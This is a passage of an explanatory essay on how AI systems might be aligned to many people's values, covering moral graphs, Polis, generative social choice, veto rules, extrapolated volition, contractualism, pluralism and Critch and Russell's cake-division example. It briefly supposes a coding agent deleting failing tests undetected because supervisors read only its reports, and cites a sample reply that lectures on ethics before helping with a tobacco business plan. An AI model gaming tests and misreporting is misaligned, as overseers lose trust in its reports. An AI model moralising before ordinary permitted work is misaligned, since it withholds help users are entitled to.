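Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed a different kind of vote in *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024). A chatbot first interviews each participant about how an AI should respond to a difficult question. It keeps asking why until it can write a *values card*, which lists what someone with that value pays attention to when choosing. For the question about betting on football, one card might list what the user's faith requires, and another, signs that betting is crowding out things the user cares about.

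Participants then read short stories about someone who moves from one value to another in a particular situation, and vote on whether that person became wiser. Each widely supported move becomes an arrow from the first card to the second. The cards and arrows form a *moral graph*, and an AI facing a similar situation would follow the values the arrows lead to. A card can gain influence even if few people wrote it, as long as others recognise it as an improvement on their own.

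The researchers tested the process with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three questions chosen to be divisive, including one that asked for advice about abortion. Afterwards, 89% said the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value didn't rank highest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked at the top without anyone designating these people as experts.

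Participants liked the process, but these results don't show that they would like the advice of an AI trained on the graph. A language model also wrote the cards and the stories, and its wording could influence the votes by making one change of mind sound wiser than another. Majority votes about wisdom can form cycles, as votes about anything else can, although a shared sense of what counts as progress would make cycles less likely.

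### Filling in the missing votes

The average participant in Anthropic's exercise cast 34 votes, equal to about 3% of the statements submitted, though moderators removed some of those statements. Platforms like Polis therefore have to work with a table of votes that is mostly empty.

To sort people into groups, Polis fills each blank with the average vote on that statement. To find statements with broad support, it calculates the following for each group and multiplies the results:

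(number who agree + 1) / (number who voted + 2)

Here is an invented example:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Overall agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement P | 48 of 60 agree | 14 of 20 agree | 78% | 0.79 × 0.68 = 0.54 |
| Statement Q | 57 of 60 agree | 8 of 20 agree | 81% | 0.94 × 0.41 = 0.38 |

Statement Q has more support overall, but P gets the higher score because most people in both groups agree with it. A group in which nobody has voted on a statement contributes 1/2.

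Both calculations assume that people who didn't vote on a statement would have voted like those who did. This may be wrong if, for example, impatient people leave before they reach the more complicated statements.

Sparse votes also make it hard to see which statements the same people support. If each of 1,000 participants votes on 34 of 1,127 statements at random, fewer than one person, on average, votes on both statements in any given pair. The organisers might learn that 60% of people support each of two statements without learning whether they are the same 60%. Daniel Halpern, Gregory Kehne and colleagues proved in *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2023) that guaranteeing fair representation takes an impractical amount of information if the platform decides in advance which statements each person will see. Their alternative shows new participants statements that look promising based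 on earlier votes. It can guarantee representation when each person votes on only a small fraction of statements, though early voters influence what later ones see.

In *generative social choice*, introduced by Sara Fish, Paul Gölz and colleagues in 2023, participants describe their opinions in their own words. A language model then fills in the missing votes by predicting how highly each person would rate any statement. It also writes new statements, looking for one that a large group would rate highly.

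Suppose 100 residents want five statements that represent the range of their opinions. The model first writes a statement whose 20th-highest rating among the residents is as high as possible. The 20 residents who rate it highest take it as their representative statement and drop out. The model repeats this with the remaining 80 residents, then 60, 40 and 20.

If the model does its job perfectly, no group of 20 or more residents can find another statement that they all rate at some level θ or higher while each rates their own representative statement among the five below θ. If such a group existed, all its members would still have been present at the start of the first round in which any of them dropped out. The model could then have written the group's preferred statement, which would have had a 20th-best rating of at least θ. The statement it chose had a 20th-best rating at least as high,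 so everyone who dropped out in that round rated it θ or higher. At least one of them belonged to the group, which contradicts the assumption that every member rated their representative statement below θ.

The guarantee assumes that the predicted ratings are correct, that the model can find the best possible statement, and that a rating means the same thing to everyone. Fish and colleagues also prove a weaker version that allows for some errors. Small groups get no protection, since the guarantee would cover the two wheelchair users only if the list had at least 50 statements. In a test on how far chatbots should personalise their answers, 93 of 100 participants felt "mostly" or "perfectly" represented by five statements. But five statements may contradict each other, in which case someone still has to resolve the disagreement.

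### Finding one statement that few would veto

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, look for a single statement that no group has strong grounds to reject. They let a share p of the population block a statement if everyone in that group prefers, to that statement, a set of alternatives that makes up more than

1 − p + ε

of what a language model would write on the topic. With ε = 0, a group of 30% can block a statement if its members agree that more than 70% of the alternatives are better. A larger ε makes blocking harder.

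Suppose the model writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a minority 1% of the time, and a slight majority of people enjoy the insult. The *Habermas machine*, an earlier system that writes group statements and selects among them with a majority-based voting rule, would choose the insult. Under the veto rule, any group larger than 1% of the population can block the insult if its members prefer the neutral summaries. But if the model wrote insults 99% of the time, blocking them would take more than 99%. The protection therefore depends on which model the organisers use and how they prompt it.

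To find an acceptable statement, the organisers draw a list of statements from the model and pick people at random, one after another. Each person strikes out the statement they like least, until one is left. The length of the list doesn't depend on the size of the population, but the formula in the proof gives about 10,800 statements for ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, which is more than anyone would read. In experiments on six political topics, 20 statements and 20 voters were usually enough for a similar procedure.

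The voters in these experiments were personas played by GPT-5 mini. Chooi and colleagues scored each chosen statement by the smallest ε at which no group could block it, so lower is better. These are the average scores for abortion:

| | Mixed voters | Progressive voters | Conservative voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Model writes a statement, knowing only the topic | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.278 |
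| Model writes a statement, with descriptions of 20 voters | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.107 |

The model's common-ground statements suited progressive voters much better than conservative ones. Among conservative voters, a statement picked at random did better than one the model wrote knowing only the topic. Chooi and colleagues had expected trouble with one-sided electorates because developers train models to suit the general population. A developer who asks a model to draft principles "everyone can accept" could get similarly biased principles without noticing.

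Simulated voters have their own problems. When Chooi and colleagues asked a model to rank 100 statements at once, it often produced nearly identical rankings for very different personas, apparently because the task was too large. It might just list the statements in the order they appeared, or in reverse. Asking it to score each statement didn't solve this. At one setting, 100 personas produced 100 different rankings, so a check for identical rankings would have found nothing wrong, but the rankings had a correlation of −0.99 with the order of presentation.

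The researchers got better results by asking for the ten best and ten worst statements, then repeating this with the rest. With this method, 98 of the 100 rankings were distinct, and the correlation with presentation order fell to 0.04. This removes an obvious error, but it doesn't show that real people with those characteristics would rank the statements the same way. Kirk and colleagues found that simulated users are far more alike than real ones, which suggests that a simulated population will find common ground too easily.

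Some of the results come from real rankings rather than simulations, including rankings from Polish local elections and the Eurovision Song Contest. Among the ordinary voting rules, the Borda count came closest to the veto standard, and choosing the option with the most first-place rankings did worst.

### Who is missing altogether?

Predicting a missing vote requires some information about the person, and many people affected by AI provide none. Anthropic's exercise included only American adults. OpenAI's consultation covered 19 countries and let participants write in their own language, but they had to read English.

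In *Who is the public?*, Dai (2026) compares several ways of choosing whom to listen to. Chat logs show how people use AI in practice, but they leave out non-users and seldom reveal what happened afterwards. Researchers can ask more precise questions in paid studies, but these typically pay up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states, and nobody knows exactly how that affects who takes part. The choice of whom to ask can change the answer. In polls that Dai describes, AI experts and Claude users were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative.

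People who don't take part lose more in a deliberative process than in an ordinary survey, because they can neither vote nor propose statements for others to vote on. If nobody who reads only Bengali takes part, the organisers may never learn that a chatbot's advice on inheritance ignores the law that applies to those readers. Reweighting the existing votes can't fix this, because nobody proposed a statement about the problem.

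Children could take part with their parents' permission and questions suited to their age, but somebody has to speak for people who haven't been born. The town of Yahaba in Japan asked some residents to imagine living there in 2060 and to negotiate on behalf of that generation. They favoured more ambitious long-term plans than residents who spoke for themselves. This shows that the role changes what people argue for, but nobody can check whether they argue for what future residents will want. Nobody can check this for a language model playing a person from 2060 either, and the model has learned from text written by people alive now or earlier.

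One advantage of written principles is that voters can use them to protect people who aren't present. Adults can support a rule about children's safety, for example. But voters have to think of the rule, care enough to vote for it, and understand what the absent people need.

### Do principles only move the disagreement?

People can agree on the wording of a principle and still want different things. A resident who opposes gambling and one who enjoys it might both vote for "be honest about the risks". The first might think only reply A, which advises against betting, is honest enough, while the second is satisfied with reply B, which explains the odds. On this view, the vote has achieved little, because whoever interprets the principle chooses between the replies.

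OpenAI's experience partly supports this objection. Its Spec included a statement that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. OpenAI acknowledges that people could interpret this statement in many ways and so rank the same replies differently, and that the results of its consultation depended on which model did the interpreting. Edelman and colleagues, who include all three creators of the moral graph, argue that unstructured text invites political slogans and needs constant patching when vague principles fail in new situations. They admit that their alternative, which would record the structure of people's values and the reasons behind them, is still mostly theoretical.

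The usual remedy is to add examples. OpenAI compares the Spec to a constitution that needs something like case law, and pairs many of its principles with sample prompts and good and bad replies. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the bad reply insists on discussing the ethics first. This example gives more guidance than a general instruction not to be judgmental. But examples help only if they cover the cases people disagree about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples in the October version have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

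There are two good replies to the objection. First, a principle can be useful even if it leaves a lot open. "Every public building must have step-free access" doesn't settle what counts as a public building, but it clearly rules out a new town hall with steps and no ramp. Second, written principles make disagreements visible. Residents can point to the text when they think the AI has broken it, and a developer who publishes the text can't change a rule without others noticing. OpenAI reports that its own staff often reached consensus once they wrote down the trade-offs precisely, though people who work for the same company probably disagree less than the public does.

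Written principles help to the extent that people agree more about what a text requires than about what they want. Developers could measure this by asking one random group which of two replies they prefer, and another which reply better follows the principle. The principle has settled most of the disagreement if the first group splits 55 to 45 and the second 95 to 5, but almost none if the second also splits 55 to 45. OpenAI's consultation collected people's preferences but had a model interpret the principles, so its 80% agreement rate doesn't measure this difference.

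## Does the target have to be one fixed specification?

A reward model or a list of principles usually applies to every user and stays the same until the developer changes it. But different people could have different targets, and an AI could keep learning its target while it works. A shared target is easier to justify for a town's tram line than for chatbot replies, which can differ from user to user.

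### What people would want if they knew more

The best-known proposal for a single target for all humanity is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). It suggests that a superintelligent AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together, rather than on their present preferences. In the simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A but his *volition* is for box B, and giving him box A wouldn't help him.

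People's choices depend on what they believe as well as what they want, and extrapolation addresses this problem. A record of Fred's choices shows only that he asked for box A, just as raters' votes may show only that they trust clean logs. If the AI corrected mistaken beliefs before combining people's wishes, some disagreements might disappear.

The AI would act only where the extrapolated wishes cohere. Strong, settled wishes would count for more, so a strong, settled wish of 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused wish of 60%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. The AI shouldn't fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying existing cheesecake. If the extrapolation became too uncertain,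 the AI would ask its programmers or shut down.

Yudkowsky proposes one target, but the whole procedure could be rewritten or abolished if humanity's extrapolated wishes called for it. He starts with humanity as a whole, instead of following each person's volition separately, for the same reason. A collective procedure could later hand decisions to individuals, but a system that started with individuals would have no way to revise its rules about who counts as an individual or how people may affect each other. Such rules matter for a six-month-old, for example, whose own wishes may not include growing into an adult.

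Extrapolation adds a new difficulty because nobody can observe the better-informed people whose wishes are supposed to count. Yudkowsky distinguishes extrapolations by their *distance* from the present person. At a short distance, we can easily check the extrapolation by telling Fred where the diamond is and seeing whether he changes his mind. At a medium distance, he would need a long education before he agreed. At a long distance, he would find his own extrapolated wishes incomprehensible. The extrapolation therefore becomes harder to check as it departs further from what he says now.

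The result may also depend on which education the AI imagines. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve an abstract mathematical puzzle. Giving the hunter-gatherer the computer scientist's knowledge might replace his wishes instead of clarifying them. Edelman and colleagues make the related objection that every attempt to idealise preferences requires someone to decide what counts as full information, which can't be determined from the preferences themselves.

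Yudkowsky considers a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the AI. But he argues that any good future would contain something horrifying to people today, much as the America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans in 1800. The judge could easily veto a good outcome, or approve a bad one that looked familiar.

None of this counts against short extrapolations. An assistant could show the resident who bets every Saturday how much she lost last year and ask whether she wants to continue. Her answer would be better evidence of what she wants than her betting record, and it would still come from her.

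### When one decision affects everyone

A more modest argument for a common target is that some AI systems make decisions for a whole society. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* gives examples such as allocating medical resources and sentencing criminal suspects. It assumes that people with coherent, tolerant moral views will keep disagreeing about such decisions. Each case still needs a single decision, such as which patient gets a hospital's only free bed.

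People can need a common rule even when each has a personal AI that serves them perfectly. Suppose 100 drivers cross a town each morning. The main road always takes 20 minutes, and a side street takes n/5 minutes when n drivers use it. Each driver's assistant recommends the side street as long as it is faster, so all 100 end up there and the trip takes 20 minutes, the same as on the main road. If only 50 used the side street, they would take 10 minutes and the others 20, for an average of 15. If the drivers took turns using it, everyone would be better off. No assistant can achieve this alone, because a driver who gives up the side street mostly saves time for other people.

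The drivers need a common rule for the side street, but they don't have to agree on how good every possible town would be. Critics and supporters of preference aggregation disagree on this point.

### Agreeing on norms instead of adding up preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people's preferences are too incomplete and changeable to serve as a target. If someone has no preference between two options, as in Chang's example of coffee and tea, a good assistant would explain the options and let them choose.

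Changing preferences are harder to deal with. If someone changes their mind because they learned something, the AI can follow the better-informed preference. But people's preferences also change when they adapt to oppressive conditions, or take up an art in order to come to love it, and then the later preference isn't necessarily better informed. An AI that serves only current preferences may shift them in undesirable ways. An AI that serves a person's past, present and future selves together has to decide how much weight to give each, which is the aggregation problem again within one person.

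The political objection is that nobody who could build an impartial planner for humanity has a good reason to, because developers have to raise money and obey the laws of particular countries. Trying to build one would also concentrate enormous power, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect the result to reflect its creators' values. This is a strong objection to handing all decisions to one system, but a weaker one to a town council averaging residents' ratings of a tram route.

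Their alternative is to align each AI system with norms for its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should help its user without harming others. They think RLHF already works somewhat like this, because developers ask raters whether a reply is helpful or harmless, not whether it would make their lives go best. Norms can also limit what a majority gets. If most users would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, the copyright holders could still have a veto.

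This approach is *contractualist*, meaning it justifies norms by whether the people they affect could agree to them. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argued that developers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, without trying to establish which moral beliefs are true. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, apply this approach to the common instructions to follow human intentions or to be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that when a system affects several parties, such instructions give incomplete guidance and don't justify the system's conduct to those parties. In their account, the right target is whatever principles a fair process produces.

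A fair process can still produce a system that behaves badly. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, traces misalignment to three interacting sources: objectives, information, and *principals*, the people a system acts for. Suppose everyone affected by a coding agent agrees that it must not delete failing tests. Even with that agreement, the agent may delete them undetected if its supervisors read only its reports.

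People may also fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that this matters little when a system hardly affects outsiders, because each group can run its own system. For systems that do affect outsiders, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that people will at least negotiate minimal safety standards. They also suggest using norms that people *would* agree to, which would avoid much of the work of negotiating. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, by Levine, Franklin and colleagues, proposes that AI systems use shortcuts to approximate such agreements when working them out in full would take too much effort.

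Hypothetical agreement has the same weakness as extrapolated volition, since nobody can observe a negotiation that never happened. But it usually requires a less speculative prediction. A town can predict whether drivers would accept turns on a side street much more easily than what they would want after centuries of moral growth, and it can check the first prediction by asking them.

Whether the two wheelchair users get step-free access may depend on what makes an agreement fair. If the town has no such access and nobody has to provide it, they have little to offer the other 98 residents in return, so a deal that benefits every party might leave access out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour a more demanding standard, under which norms need a justification nobody can reasonably reject. The wheelchair users could reasonably reject a town they can't enter. But if access to every building would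 cost half the budget, the other residents might have a reasonable objection too. Deciding between these claims means judging how much each side stands to lose, so this contractualist standard still requires weighing people against each other. But the weighing happens one norm at a time, in terms people can argue about, and nobody has to supply a complete utility function.

### Several answers and several systems

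For chatbots, developers can avoid some of these conflicts by giving more than one answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes three ways to do this, which can be applied to the question about betting on football:

- **Overton pluralism** means giving every reasonable answer. Reply C, which lays out why people disagree, comes closest. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views a society finds acceptable.
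- **Steerable pluralism** means adopting a particular perspective on request. The model would give a user who asks for religious advice reply A, and a user who asks about odds reply B.
- **Distributional pluralism** means giving answers in the same proportions as a population would. If Canadians' views of gambling carried over to chatbot replies, a model matched to Canada would advise against betting about 27% of the time.

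Distributional pluralism suits a model that simulates survey respondents better than one that gives advice, because the view a user hears depends on chance. The other two leave developers to decide which answers are reasonable and which perspectives a user may select. People with strong views are unlikely to agree on these questions.

More of one kind of pluralism can mean less of another. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) compared the original version of Llama 2, an early open model from Meta, with Meta's chat-trained version, sampling five answers from each version to each of a set of contested yes/no questions. Most of the original version's answers took one side. Most of the chat version's answers presented both sides, so each covered more views, but they resembled each other more. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single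 small model to give several perspectives directly, whereas an earlier system consulted separate models of different communities and used another model to summarise their answers.

*Personalisation* steers a model toward one user's values, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes it as steerable pluralism. It can be hard to tell whether the steering has worked. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models follow an organisation's own way of reaching decisions. In one domain, models that differed greatly in how well they did this made about equally accurate decisions. A model might therefore match its user's past choices without sharing the user's reasons, and choose wrongly in a case where those reasons matter.

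Even perfect personalisation is not enough when one user's choice affects others, as with the drivers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an assistant should promote its user's interests only within limits that protect everyone else. If an angry user wanted help hurting someone, the assistant might refuse or try to dissuade the user. Shared rules would then cover effects on other people, and personal settings would cover the rest. People can disagree about where the boundary lies. A user who enjoys betting may regard it as a private matter, while a neighbour may object that it harms the families of people who lose their savings.

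Groups could also have their own AI systems. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to diners who disagree about where to eat and split up instead of forcing a minority to go somewhere they dislike. Developers could form the groups in advance, for example by country, or collect everyone's feedback first and then group people who want similar things. The second method fits the finding that opinions on everyday chatbot prompts vary much more within countries than between them. A group that felt badly served could also pool its resources and build its own system.

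However, using separate systems may divide people unnecessarily, and a national government can't run two conflicting systems for the same citizens without in effect dividing the country. Conitzer and colleagues also point out that AI systems with different goals, unlike restaurants, may come into conflict. If the systems are powerful enough, that risk is a reason to share one system.

### Could the AI keep learning its target forever?

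In an assistance game, the AI can keep a probability for each utility function a person might have and update these probabilities as it learns more, so it never has to settle on one function. It can do this for each person in a group, but it still has to decide how much each person counts.

Suppose a new tram stop would benefit Resident 1 by either 6 or 2, which the AI considers equally likely, and would cost Resident 2 exactly 3. The AI can ask Resident 1 before deciding. Its best course depends on Resident 2's weight relative to Resident 1's:

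| Weight on Resident 2 | If the benefit is 6 | If the benefit is 2 | Is it worth asking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 − 1.5 = 4.5, build | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, build | No |
| 1 | 6 − 3 = 3, build | 2 − 3 = −1, don't build | Yes |
| 3 | 6 − 9 = −3, don't build | 2 − 9 = −7, don't build | No |

The AI therefore needs weights even to decide which questions are worth asking. Making it uncertain about the weights as well doesn't remove the problem. If it assigns equal probability to weights of 0.5 and 3 and maximises the expected total, it acts as if the weight were 1.75. Nothing either resident says about their own preferences would show which weight is right.

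People also have different beliefs, which makes fixed weights inefficient by people's own standards. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) derives this result, and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates it with a robot that has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

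If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. Suppose it instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob, so both prefer this policy. But no fixed weights can produce it. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, then whatever the colour, the robot gives everything to Bob when r is below 1/3, cuts the cake in half when r is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives everything to Alice when r is above 2/3. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot is indifferent between halving the cake and giving it all to one particular person, so it still can't give the whole cake to Alice in one case and to Bob in the other.

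A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy is better for one person without being worse for another. Critch and Russell prove that, when each person judges policies by their own beliefs, a Pareto-optimal policy must at every step choose the action that maximises

w_1 × P_1 × E_1 + w_2 × P_2 × E_2

for some starting weights w_1 and w_2. Here P_1 is the probability that the first person's original beliefs gave to everything the AI has observed so far, given its actions, and E_1 is the utility that person would now expect from the action. P_2 and E_2 are the same for the second person. With equal starting weights, which can be left out, the robot sees a red cake and compares:

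| Action | Alice's term | Bob's term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | 0.9 × 30 = 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Half each | 0.9 × 20 = 18 | 0.1 × 20 = 2 | 20 |
| All to Bob | 0 | 0.1 × 30 = 3 | 3 |

Alice's weight is now effectively nine times Bob's because she predicted the colour better. If they had shared the same beliefs, P_1 and P_2 would always be equal, so the weights would never change and the result would be the fixed weighted sum in Harsanyi's theorem.

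The shifts can become very large. Suppose an AI runs the town for ten years, and each year one resident assigns a 60% probability to what then happens while another assigns it 40%. The ratio of their weights grows by a factor of 1.5 each year, so if they start equal, they end up with about 98% and 2% of their combined weight. The second resident loses almost all influence, even over matters unrelated to the predictions.

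Both residents would have accepted this at the start, because each expected to be right. But their agreement is spurious, like the two men's agreement to duel. Betting on the cake gives Alice and Bob a combined utility of 30 whatever the colour, while cutting it in half gives 40. Under Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's rule, Alice and Bob's agreement to bet wouldn't count.

Critch and Russell give a practical reason for respecting such bets. Two countries that can't agree on a policy for a shared AI may each build their own and neglect safety as they race to make it powerful. A shared system that each side expects to benefit from could prevent that. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the parties must still be willing to keep to the arrangement after one of them has lost its bets. A country that had lost most of its influence would have a strong motive to leave.

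The theorem also doesn't determine the starting weights. A policy that always gives Alice the whole cake is Pareto-optimal too, since any other policy would leave her with less. Even an AI that never stops learning about people's preferences and beliefs would need someone to decide how much each person counts at the beginning.
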